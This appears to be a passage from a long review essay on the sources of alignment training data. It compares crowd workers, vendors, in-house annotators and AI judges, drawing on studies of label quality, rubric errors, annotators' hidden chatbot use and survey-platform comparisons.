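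Some patterns might come from the task itself. A dataset about the duration of events, for example, will contain many questions starting with "How long". To check this, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without samples for two of the datasets. The dominant pattern was much rarer without samples, so the samples had evidently narrowed what people wrote.

A model can learn the pattern instead of the task. On a dataset of numerical questions, a model trained only on questions that fit the pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. Training on a wider variety of questions nearly eliminated the gap.

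These crowdworkers were writing test questions, but demonstrations for alignment carry a similar risk. If a developer shows its in-house team three model answers that all open with a compliment, the team will probably write more answers that open the same way. Closer supervision could make this worse by teaching everyone the same examples more thoroughly. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool of examples, which any employer could do.

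### Three roles for an annotator

If an annotator marks an answer as harmful and the developer's researchers disagree, whether the annotator has made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the annotator. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgment to cases its researchers have no time to judge, so the researchers can overrule them. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks, which gives the developer reason to reconsider its view. Or they may have authority to decide because they represent the people the system affects.

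The requirements for selecting and checking annotators suggest some labor arrangements, though Coyne does not assign one to each role. The table lists the two kinds of evidence separately because they need different people.

| Role | Example | What counts as an error | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Choosing differently from the developer | Direct management, with researchers' answers as the test |
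| Supply evidence about facts | Is this dose of medicine correct? | Being wrong about the dose | Qualified experts from any source, free to contradict the developer |
| Supply evidence about opinion | Is it offensive to repeat a song's lyrics? | Misreporting what the community thinks | A representative sample, surveyed like a poll |
| Decide with authority | Should the model take sides in a political controversy? | Mainly a faulty procedure, such as a biased selection of people | A randomly chosen panel that the developer does not overrule |

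A check that improves data for one role can make them worse for another. Suppose 40% of a community finds a certain answer offensive, and a representative panel of 100 reflects this exactly. The developer's researchers think the answer is fine, and their screening test removes half of the 40 people who object but nobody else. Of the remaining 80, 20 object, or 25%. The chance that two panel members agree has risen from 52% to about 63%, so the data look more reliable, but the estimate of community opinion is off by 15 points. If the developer had only wanted people who share its researchers' judgment, the same screening would have improved the data.

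Coyne finds that well-known projects mix annotators' roles. OpenAI chose and calibrated InstructGPT's annotators to match its researchers, which fits the first role, but told them to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to use. Anthropic gave its annotators light instructions in 2022, which suggests that it wanted independent evidence, but it also held regular discussions of hard cases that exposed them to the researchers' opinions. Coyne suspects that unclear roles partly explain why agreement is often low.

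The proposed remedy is to ask a separate question about each quality, with its own annotators, instructions and checks. A developer could ask doctors whether a dose is correct, its own staff whether the tone is right, and a public panel whether the topic is acceptable. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the judgments when they conflict.

### Who controls the question

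Critics of this view can accept most of the evidence and reply that how the work is organized determines who writes the question, who may query it and whose values the answers represent.

Skywork's researchers, for example, wrote their own protocol, and some of them also worked as annotators, so they could see where it failed. The protocol also depended on how much time annotators could spend, since a pair took anywhere from ten seconds to five minutes. A developer that copied it but paid a flat rate per pair might not get the same data.

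Annotators also need somebody to ask when a question is unclear. OpenAI's researchers in the Reddit project resolved most of their disagreements through discussion, whereas the annotators in Sofia labeled faces with a client's crude racial categories. Better instructions would have helped them, but the client had little chance of learning that its instructions were bad.

If a well-written question were enough, different workforces should answer it similarly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* with texts from 14 political science studies. The three, all PhD students, labeled the texts without discussing them, and 165 crowdworkers used the same written rules. The crowdworkers disagreed most on the texts that also divided the PhD students, and clarifying one vague set of rules brought the students' labels closer together. Both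 results support the idea that ambiguity causes much of the disagreement.

But the crowdworkers agreed with the PhD students much less than recent AI models did, even with identical rules. Nakamura and colleagues had expected this because crowdworkers have less reason to pay attention. The students had also prepared the rules, which may have helped them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a good question makes the workforce unimportant. Skywork changed the protocol but kept the same annotators, and Nakamura and colleagues compared different annotators under the same rules, so neither experiment can show whether the protocol or the workforce matters more.

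The employer's influence is most direct when annotators are supposed to represent other people. *PluriHarms* finds that judgments of harm depend on the person as well as the prompt, and that predictions tailored to individuals are more accurate than predictions based on consensus. The annotators for both *PluriHarms* and HelpSteer2 all lived in the United States and worked in English, so a developer cannot learn from either dataset what people elsewhere would find harmful.

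The kind of pool a developer needs depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains many kinds of people, from a representative one, which contains them in roughly the same proportions as the population. Diversity matters more for discovering harms, because one person with the relevant experience may notice a danger that everyone else misses. A developer needs a representative pool to estimate public opinion or to claim that the annotators have authority to decide. If the annotators are only extending the developer's judgment, the pool doesn't need to be diverse or representative.

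None of the usual labor arrangements provides a representative pool of annotators by default. In-house teams are small and selected, vendors recruit for skill, and people on crowd platforms choose their own tasks. Even in a large crowd, a few people can produce most of the data, as about 20 annotators did for Anthropic's 2022 data. A developer that wants a representative sample therefore also has to limit how much each person contributes or adjust for unequal contributions afterward.

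## The case that AI feedback makes human labor arrangements matter less

Arguments about supervision, pay and voting all depend on a person making each judgment, but models and software now make the judgments for a growing share of training data. A model can compare two answers for a cent or two, and software can check whether a program runs or a sum is right. On this view, developers need people mainly to write the principles and rubrics that models apply. A developer's own staff can do much of that, so it matters little who employs or manages the thousands of annotators who used to compare answers.

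### From a written principle to a reward

Suppose a developer wants its model to admit ignorance. It writes a principle, such as "prefer the answer that is honest about what it doesn't know", and gives it to a second model, the judge, along with a user's question and two answers. The judge picks the answer that better fits the principle. Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so the developer asks again with the order reversed. The final record lists a chosen and a rejected answer, as an annotator's comparison would, and the developer can fit a reward model to such records with the same formula it would use for human comparisons.

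*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) dates AI feedback to 2022, when Anthropic's Constitutional AI project used a model's comparisons for harmlessness and people's comparisons for helpfulness. Some later systems skip the reward model and use an AI judge to score each new answer during training. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from one set of answers and may then have to score very different ones.

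How often an AI judge agrees with people depends heavily on how the developer asks the question. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared several models' judgments with about 1,000 human judgments. The table gives the agreement rates for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model.

| What the judge does | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two answers | 73% | 68% | 60% |
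| Gives each answer a score | 79% | 74% | 82% |

Changing the format raises the same model's kappa on harmlessness from 0.21 to 0.63, so a developer that replaces its annotators with a model still has to design the question well.

Code often needs no judge, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Dzieza's 2026 feature, in the Chinese version by 科技迷M, describes software engineering as an exception in this respect. Developers order rubrics for work such as financial analyses and advertisements because no objective test shows whether it is good.

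### What the same money buys

The most direct evidence for this view compares human and AI feedback at equal cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers, and an AI comparison at one to two cents. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI ones to train a helpful assistant. An earlier study had used the same number of examples from each source, which hides the difference in price.

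For the AI data, a small chat model wrote conversations in the voice of randomly chosen characters and ended each with two candidate answers. A larger model voted 32 times on each pair, and the majority vote determined the chosen answer. Almost all the money went to this voting ($1,053 of $1,068 for the helpfulness data). Banerjee and colleagues then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or AI data. Each model learned first to imitate the chosen answers and then to prefer them to the rejected ones. Another AI judge measured how often the trained model's answer beat a reference answer.

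On helpfulness, most of the benefit from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, and spending more then stopped helping. One model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, made little difference up to $1,000. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons, the human data beat the best AI result for two of the three models.

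On summaries, models trained on the human data never did as well as those trained on AI data, although the human data came from OpenAI's closely managed Reddit project. Llama-3.1-8B won 59% of the time with $13,000 of human data, compared with at most 72% with AI data. Price doesn't fully explain the gap. Qwen-2.5-7B won 53% of the time after training on 12,000 human comparisons, and it did better with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 AI comparisons, which cost a few hundred dollars.

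The AI data may have produced better results because of its answers rather than its judgments. Models that begin by imitating the chosen answers will do better if those answers are good, and a much newer model wrote the answers in the AI data, while the OpenAI annotators were choosing between summaries from 2020. To isolate the effect of the judgments, researchers would have to give the same pairs to people and to an AI judge, then train a model on each set of labels.

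The scoring could also favor AI data if the judge has similar preferences to the model that labeled it. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the judge about as often as with each other. With so few comparisons, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

AI labels did slightly better in a less controlled comparison. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained models on five public preference datasets. Training on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, raised one model's average benchmark score from 50.1 to 51.4, while training on HelpSteer, which people labeled, raised it to 50.4. But HelpSteer is small, and about a third of its prompts were mediocre or poor. An independent reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs in either dataset, so neither source of labels looked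 clearly more reliable.

The kind of human data mattered a great deal in Banerjee and colleagues' tests. One dataset inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made every model worse. The votes may not be the only cause, since forum comments are also poor examples of how an assistant should write. Still, a developer buying human data cannot assume that all sources are equally good.

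Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and AI comparisons almost never beat using the better source alone. For the mixtures, they spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data, because at lower shares the cheap AI comparisons would far outnumber the human ones. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B won 52% to 56% of the time with the mixtures, less than with either source alone.

These mixtures did not send people the questions on which they were most useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tests methods that do, by choosing a human or AI answer for each item. With Anthropic's Sonnet as the AI, the researchers compared choosing by the content of the question with choosing by how consistently the AI repeated its answer. The content method caught 191 human corrections that the consistency method missed, and missed 26 that the consistency method caught. The extra corrections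 were mostly about which reply people prefer and cultural judgments. But the content method also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones, so people's reliability still affected the result.

### A few people, many answers

AI companies still use human annotators. Mercor alone pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Some of the work is ordinary rating. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several answers. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

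Critics of the AI-feedback view add that where models have taken over the judging, the change has concentrated human influence and mistakes among fewer people. Suppose a training run produces 1,000 answers to each task and scores them all with that task's rubric. A professional who writes 100 rubrics then affects the scores of 100,000 answers, while an annotator who makes 100 comparisons affects 100 records.

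Few error rates have been measured for such work. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, experts wrote the scoring criteria, and reviewers checked a random sample of the work. Independent experts then judged the finished criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. At that rate, a rubric with 17 criteria, like OpenAI's example about the unresponsive neighbor, would have about a two-thirds chance of containing at least one disputed criterion if disputes were scattered at random. The check also can't reveal omissions, because the independent experts judged only the criteria that were already there.

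Models make mistakes in rubrics as well. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts flagged 11% of the items in rubrics written entirely by models as empty, wrong or unclear. Some items referred to papers that don't exist. The difference from *PRBench* is weak evidence on whether people write better rubrics, because the two studies covered different subjects and checked the rubrics differently.

The way vendors commission difficult tasks may increase the error rate. Developers sometimes want only tasks that their model fails, and a wrong answer key makes a correct answer look like a failure. Suppose experts draft 1,000 tasks, 50 with wrong keys, and the model can solve 80% of all tasks. It fails 190 of the 950 tasks with correct keys and appears to fail all 50 with wrong keys. The vendor therefore delivers 240 tasks, 21% of which have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the tasks the experts drafted.

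Models can help find these errors. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a system that revises a rubric where several models' attempts at the task diverge. If models from different companies agree on an answer that contradicts the reference answer, somebody should check the reference. An audit of 19 tasks found that the reference was wrong on 11. The system had apparently already singled out the audited tasks, so the figure isn't an error rate for the whole test set.

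A developer can correct a bad rubric and score every answer again, but thousands of careless comparisons are hard even to identify. A few hundred rubrics are also few enough for researchers to discuss with the people who wrote them, as OpenAI's researchers did with annotators in the Reddit project. A developer that gets tens of thousands of rubrics from a vendor again depends on the vendor's deadlines and reviewers. AI feedback therefore weakens concerns about who makes routine comparisons more than concerns about who writes the standards.

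### When annotators use chatbots themselves

Some data that developers buy as human judgment may come from a model. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize medical abstracts for their study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study, then applied it to 46 new summaries. It labeled 21 (46%) as machine-written at a 50% probability cutoff and 15 (33%) at a 98% cutoff.

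Keystroke records supported the result. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. But the sample was tiny, and a chatbot saves a lot of effort in summarizing a technical text.

The follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), found a similar rate of chatbot use, about a third, among 161 workers on Prolific. In a second experiment with 720 workers, asking people directly not to use chatbots and showing the text as an image, which they couldn't copy, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them indirectly to use their own words had little effect. The machine-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones but were much more alike. This might be an improvement for a developer that wants a good summary, but one that is paying for a range of human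 views would not get it.

The newest evidence suggests that such use is much rarer in ordinary research studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users and matched them to the users' 712,930 submissions on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to 1% of submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it on at least one submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

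This is stronger evidence than a classifier's estimate, but it may not apply to alignment work. Chatbot use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and writing a rubric takes hours and pays well. The histories also left out other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers used regularly.

The choice of platform seems to matter too. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey about drones with roughly 50 people on each of two platforms. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm this, but detection errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

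### Do vendors or in-house teams catch more of it?

Published research doesn't seem to compare chatbot use by in-house annotators and crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) mentions in-house annotation as one way researchers have tried to avoid the problem, but doesn't measure whether it works. Of 100 researchers in the survey who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had noticed chatbot use, mainly from writing style and suspiciously fast completion.

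Vendors dismiss workers for using chatbots, but the known cases don't show how many others go undetected. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors on OpenAI projects say dismissals were common. One document described detection software as unreliable and instructed reviewers to judge "the overall pattern" instead of using it. Mercor said it invests heavily in detection and removes anyone it catches. But the retail specialist in Dzieza's feature switched off Mercor's monitoring software before using chatbots, then asked another chatbot to make her text sound more human.

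Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many people when chatbot use is rare. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% for the company's own detector. If 100 of 10,000 submissions involve a chatbot and the detector catches them all, it will also flag about 59 of the other 9,900, so more than a third of the flagged submissions will be false positives. The detector also covers only open-ended answers, while Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions included ratings, choices or other short answers. Preference comparisons are choices of this kind, so researchers who might notice a change in a familiar annotator's writing would have no writing to check.

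Annotators' hidden use of chatbots is especially harmful when developers use human labels to check an AI judge. Suppose a judge agrees with people 70% of the time, but 30% of the supposedly human labels come from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 95% of the time. The measured agreement will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 77.5%, so the judge will look better than it is. A small set of real human labels can be very valuable for such checks. In research that uses models to label text, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) finds that even 100 human labels guard against false findings better than sophisticated corrections to the model's labels.

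A developer can test the effect of AI tools it supplies, because it knows which annotators had them. Skywork's annotators produced more useful data with search and AI assistance than without. A developer should still check whether people just accept what a tool suggests. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a suitable experiment, in which some annotators label 200 quotations unaided and others see suggested labels, with or without a note that an AI produced them. If the groups' labels differ, the suggestions have influenced people. A developer can't make that comparison when annotators hide their chatbot use, because it doesn't know who worked unaided.

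## Do crowds, vendors and in-house teams differ when compared directly?

If direct management makes data good, an in-house team should beat a vendor or a crowd at the same task. If the question annotators are asked matters more than who employs them, all three should produce similar data from the same instructions. Labor researchers would expect the data from two vendors to differ as much as the vendors' working conditions do. Few studies have compared sources of alignment data, so some of the best evidence comes from psychologists, who recruit survey participants on the same crowd platforms.

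### Five places to find survey respondents

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same short survey to 2,729 people from five sources in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*. Mechanical Turk and Prolific are open marketplaces. CloudResearch also recruits on Mechanical Turk, but it filters out workers it hasn't approved and those with suspicious locations. The survey company Qualtrics works more like a vendor. Its representative arranges recruitment through other platforms, and the customer doesn't find out which ones or what the participants earn. The last source was a university's own pool of psychology students, who took part for course credit.

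The survey included five attention checks. One asked for the answer to 3 × 4, and another included "red-blue colorblindness", which does not exist, in a list of conditions. Douglas and colleagues counted people as good respondents if they passed at least four checks, took at least three minutes, wrote no nonsense in the comment box, and said at the end that their answers were good enough to use. Good respondents also could not share an account, internet address or location with another participant, but the address and location rules did not apply to the students, who lived on one campus.

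| Source | Good respondents | Cost per good respondent | Recognized a video they had been shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 26% | $4.36 | 52% |
| CloudResearch | 62% | $2.00 | 82% |
| Prolific | 68% | $1.90 | 83% |
| Qualtrics | 53% | $8.17 | 75% |
| Student pool | 53% | $0 | 73% |

Mechanical Turk was the cheapest paid source per person, at $1.15 compared with $1.29 on Prolific, but it cost more than twice as much per good respondent because so few people passed.

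The video test gives a result similar to the 26%, even though two of the conditions behind that figure may be too strict. Only 53% of Mechanical Turk workers had a location to themselves and only 54% vouched for their own answers, so these conditions account for most of the failures. Yet two people in the same place may both answer carefully, and someone who admits to being distracted is being honest. In the video test, participants watched one of three short videos and later picked its description from a list of three. If everyone who had not paid attention guessed, a third of them would be right. A score of 52% then means that about 28% of the Mechanical Turk workers knew the answer, compared with about 75% of the people on Prolific.

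Like other psychology surveys, this one is only a rough guide to annotation, because its checks detect inattention rather than poor judgment.

People had also chosen their platforms, so the groups differed from the start. The average age was 64 on Qualtrics and 19 in the student pool. Mechanical Turk still came last after Douglas and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics, while the small difference between Prolific and CloudResearch was no longer statistically significant. Self-selection is less of a problem for a buyer than for a scientist, because a buyer who pays for a platform also gets the people who chose it. But the buyer can't conclude that Prolific's rules would make Mechanical Turk's workers more careful.

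### How filters change the ranking

CloudResearch's result is the most useful of the five because its participants are Mechanical Turk workers who have been filtered. Filtering raised the share of good respondents from 26%, the lowest of the five, to 62%, the second highest.

Companies have disputed the results of such comparisons. Researchers affiliated with Prolific, including its chief executive, published a comparison in which Prolific had the best data. CloudResearch's team replied that the researchers had switched off many of its quality filters. According to Douglas and colleagues, the Prolific team then published the findings again with a second study that used the filters. Readers of the claim that Prolific beats CloudResearch therefore need to know which filters were on.

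A later comparison found an even larger reversal. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025) recruited two groups through Pollfish, which places surveys inside mobile apps. One group came through Pollfish's own interface, where software removes suspect responses, and the other came through an outside channel without that filter. The filtered group passed the most attention checks of any group in the study, and the unfiltered group passed the fewest. A filtered response cost $3 and an unfiltered one $0.95. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the filtered group also used a different survey tool and 59% of the people who started did not finish, compared with 17% of the others.

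Some filters are much less effective. Qualtrics rejected only 26 of the 467 responses it collected for the same study, and the remaining respondents still passed fewer checks than those on Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

Mechanical Turk did about as well as Prolific in this study, although Esch and colleagues required only that participants live in the United States. Douglas and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 100 completed surveys and a 95% approval rating, but still got much worse results from Mechanical Turk. The two teams used different checks and probably reached different workers. Whatever the reason, a platform's rank in one study is a poor guide to its rank in another.

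The newest comparison, *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026), covers six platforms but uses data from 2021. It examines whether older and younger people recruited online differ in the usual ways. The researchers kept no records of people who failed the opening attention checks, so the study can't show which platform had the most careless participants, though later exclusions hint that it was Mechanical Turk. The researchers aimed for 210 people per platform but ended up with only 175 from Mechanical Turk, the smallest sample, because many of the people they excluded for poor data came from there.

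Cohen and colleagues also review earlier comparisons, which reached different conclusions. One found no difference in quality between Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and another found little difference between Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics. A third, by Stagnaro and colleagues, found that Prolific and CloudResearch had more careful participants, while Lucid, a service that draws on many market-research panels, had a sample closer to the general population. Mechanical Turk did badly on both measures. The right platform for a developer therefore depends on whether it mainly needs annotators to work carefully or to represent the general population.

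### Llama 2 and its vendors

Careful survey respondents are not necessarily good judges of model answers. For a test of automated judges in *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) screened 50 people on Prolific, all native English speakers with a university degree and an approval rating above 99%. They gave each person ten pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, and required nine correct choices. They kept 16 people. Some of the other 34 may have dropped out rather than failed, but a good record on Prolific evidently did not guarantee that someone would pass.

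The best-known statement about vendors of alignment data comes from Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), which reports that "different annotation platforms and vendors can result in markedly different downstream model performance". Meta was well placed to notice this because it bought a lot of data and trained models on it. But the paper doesn't name the vendors or report how many examples each supplied or how the resulting models scored. Meta also did not publish whether the vendors worked from the same instructions on the same kinds of prompts. Training on mostly poems from one vendor and mostly code from another would produce different models even if the vendors' annotators were equally good.

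Meta did describe how it chose annotators, and its process resembles direct management more than an ordinary purchase. Candidates took four tests:

1. A timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing.
2. A test of 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them, which required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria.
3. A test of 31 questions on judging answers, which required agreement with Meta's team on at least 27, or 87%.
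4. A writing test with at least six prompts, which Meta's staff graded by hand.

Content managers then read the demonstrations, approved the good ones, corrected small faults, and returned the rest with feedback. Meta stopped collecting after 27,540 demonstrations. Its results had improved notably when it replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with a much smaller number from its own vendors. This is evidence for careful selection and review, but the outside data also differed in subject and style, and Meta found much of it unsuited to conversation.

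A single vendor's workforce can also change. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) tests whether this change shows in the models' writing by comparing the counts of neighboring word pairs in each model's text with those in samples of Nigerian and American English. Before alignment training, the two models were about equally close to each variety. Training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also preferred "it is" to "it's", which fits the formal English that Nigerian schools teach.

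The evidence is indirect. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale's Nigerian annotators, and other parts of the training changed between the two models. Meta's reviewers also edited the style of Llama 2's demonstrations, so the formality may have come from the reviewers. The word "delve", which many people attribute to Nigerian annotators, appeared 7 times in Llama 2's text and 12 times in a similar amount from Llama 3.1, which is too few to support a conclusion.

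### Demonstrations by employees, volunteers and researchers

Developers of open models have released several sets of demonstrations, and the sources of these sets differ from one another more clearly than Meta's vendors do. The table also includes Meta's set for comparison.

| Set | Who produced it | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | About 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 examples | No quality ratings |
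| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | Quality ratings by other volunteers |
| LIMA | Researchers picked most of 1,000 examples from websites and an existing dataset, and wrote others | The researchers' own choice |
| Llama 2 | Vendors' annotators wrote 27,540 examples | Meta's tests, then review |

Dolly is in-house data in the sense that the company's own employees wrote it. But they wrote an average of three examples each, so few can have had much practice or feedback. LIMA came from researchers who chose nearly everything themselves. If both count as in-house, you can't tell much from the label about how anyone selected or checked the work.

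Snorkel AI found many poor answers in both Dolly and OpenAssistant, and inconsistent quality ratings from OpenAssistant's volunteers. It did not say which dataset was worse, and it has a commercial reason to point out such problems because it sells tools for sorting training data.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) comes closer to a fair comparison because it trained the same models, from Meta's first LLaMA family, separately on several of these datasets. One of its tests gives a model text about minority groups and measures how often the model's continuation is toxic. The table shows the results for two sizes of LLaMA. ShareGPT, in the last row, consists of conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to share, so ChatGPT wrote the answers.

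| Training data | Toxic continuations, first size | Toxic continuations, second size |
|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA) | 83% | 85% |
| Dolly (employees) | 79% | 72% |
| OpenAssistant (volunteers) | 5% | 39% |
| ShareGPT (ChatGPT) | 3% | 6% |

On this test, models trained on data from unpaid volunteers did far better than models trained on data from a company's employees. The most likely reason is the difference in what the two groups wrote about. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) describes Dolly, the employees' dataset, as instructions for tasks such as brainstorming, summarizing and extracting information. Such tasks seldom show a model how to respond to an insult. The paper reused these models because their training and formatting were the same. The volunteers' data also had very different effects on the two sizes of LLaMA, so the result depends on the model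 as well as the data.

LIMA differs from Dolly in a similar way. *LIMIT* (2023), a study of how much data such training needs, describes LIMA as open-ended questions with answers several paragraphs long, in the tone of an AI assistant. Many of Dolly's tasks, such as classification, need only a short answer. If a model trained on LIMA chats better, the cause could be the researchers' judgment, the longer answers or the choice of questions. Isolating the effect of the labor source would require employees, volunteers and vendors to answer the same prompts.

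### Researchers against two vendors

One study gave the same items to different annotation sources, although it was about product reviews rather than alignment. In *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) wanted a small model to list what a product is good for from a customer's review. A review of a tablet, for example, might mention research and keeping in touch while traveling. Annotators had to ignore uses that had disappointed the customer, and many reviews mentioned no uses at all.

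Seven of the researchers divided 2,000 reviews among themselves and labeled them. Two vendors, hired through an Amazon marketplace, labeled the same reviews, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers then trained identical small models on each set of labels and tested them on 2,000 new reviews. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Source of the labels | Overall score | Accuracy of the uses it found |
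|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| The researchers | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Vendor A | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Vendor B | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The model trained on the researchers' labels scored twice as high as the one trained on the better vendor's. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the results on reviews that mention a use and reviews that don't, so it is low if either result is low. For example, a model that scored 0.95 on reviews without uses and 0.20 on reviews with them would have a harmonic mean of 0.33, while one that scored 0.90 and 0.45 would have 0.60. If 30% of reviews mentioned a use, the two models' average scores across all reviews would be much closer, at 0.73 and 0.77.

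The vendors' main fault was missing uses. The researchers found uses in about 30% of the training reviews, vendor A in 24% and vendor B in 18%. When the models trained on vendor data did find a use, they were only moderately less accurate, as the last column shows.

The researchers also had an advantage because they had defined the task and labeled the test reviews themselves. As in OpenAI's Reddit project, the test therefore measures how well each source reproduced the researchers' standard, not whether the vendors were wrong about the products. The researchers' own labels often differed too, with an average agreement score of only 0.51 when they labeled 100 reviews six times.

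GPT-4's result makes the vendors' failure harder to excuse, because the labeling standard could apparently be conveyed in writing. The researchers gave GPT-4 a written prompt with six worked examples, and its labels were as useful for training as their own. It had no access to their discussions, although it did benefit from their testing four prompts on reviews they had labeled and choosing the best. Kohlenberg and colleagues valued having a contact person at each vendor to correct misunderstandings, but they don't report how much feedback the vendors' annotators received. Haste could explain the missing uses as well as poor instructions could, since "none" is the quickest answer.

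The result fits Nakamura and colleagues' finding that AI models agreed with PhD students more than crowdworkers did. In Snow and colleagues' study, crowds matched experts, but their tasks were much quicker than reading a long review to find every successful use.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Label Studio's *Should you run RLHF in-house or bring in a partner?* warns, without citing a source, that crowdsourced annotators can make up to ten times as many errors as "managed internal teams". The figure matches one from a study that the software company Hivemind presented at a conference in 2019, and probably comes from it.

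Hivemind gave three tasks to workers on a crowd platform and to a managed team. A CloudFactory vice president described the results in a sponsored article on VentureBeat. In the easiest task, workers opened a document and copied out three numbers. The crowd workers got at least one number wrong in 7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the managed team. When Hivemind doubled the crowd workers' pay, their error rate fell to just under 5%.

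The gaps were much smaller on the other two tasks. In one, workers guessed how many stars a reviewer had given a company. The managed team was right about half the time. The crowd was about as accurate as the managed team on good reviews, but on bad ones it was right about 20% of the time, no better than chance. In the other task, workers classified the hazard behind a product recall. The crowd was right in 50% to 60% of cases and the managed team in 75% to 85%, so the crowd made roughly twice as many errors.

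The managed team belonged to CloudFactory, whose page for the full report, *Crowd vs. Managed Team*, states that Hivemind used its workforce. CloudFactory doesn't disclose who paid for the study, but it has used the result in its marketing. It advertised that its workers had beaten a leading crowdsourcing vendor by up to 25% on quality measures, which is far less than ten times.

The claim has therefore changed. A vendor's team is now described as "internal", and an error rate for copying numbers is used in advice about preference comparisons. Label Studio's owner, HumanSignal, sells both annotation software and a managed annotation service.

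Even for copying numbers, the figure compares single workers. If crowd workers made mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would be wrong about 0.3% of the time, slightly less often than the managed team. Whether the vote is better value depends on the price of collecting five answers. Pay may have differed in form as well as amount, since CloudFactory promotes the report partly as evidence on paying workers by the hour instead of by the task.

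### Variation within each type

Hivemind tested one crowd and one managed team, CloudFactory, so its results cannot show whether the difference came from the type of workforce or from the particular groups tested. Another crowd platform might have done as well as CloudFactory, or another vendor as badly as the crowd. A study needs at least two sources of the same type to separate these effects.

In the survey comparisons, the two crowd marketplaces differed more from each other than from the other sources. Mechanical Turk and Prolific were 42 percentage points apart in the share of good respondents, and filtering alone made a difference of 36 points on Mechanical Turk. Qualtrics, the source most like a vendor, fell between the two marketplaces, as did the university's own pool, so ranking the sources by type would have put them in the wrong order.

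There is less evidence on vendors. In Kohlenberg and colleagues' study, the two vendors' overall scores differed by 0.12, and the better vendor scored 0.30 below the researchers. The gap between vendors and researchers was clearly larger than the gap between the two vendors, but the researchers had written and labeled the test themselves. Meta saw marked differences among vendors and platforms but did not publish their size. There seems to be no comparison of two developers' in-house annotators on the same task.

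Crowds differ from one another at least as much as they differ from a vendor-like panel, so knowing only that data came from "a crowd" tells a developer very little about its quality. The same is probably true of vendors, though the evidence is mainly Meta's own account. It is still unclear whether a well-chosen vendor can match a developer's own researchers, and the little direct evidence favors the researchers when their own judgment is the standard.

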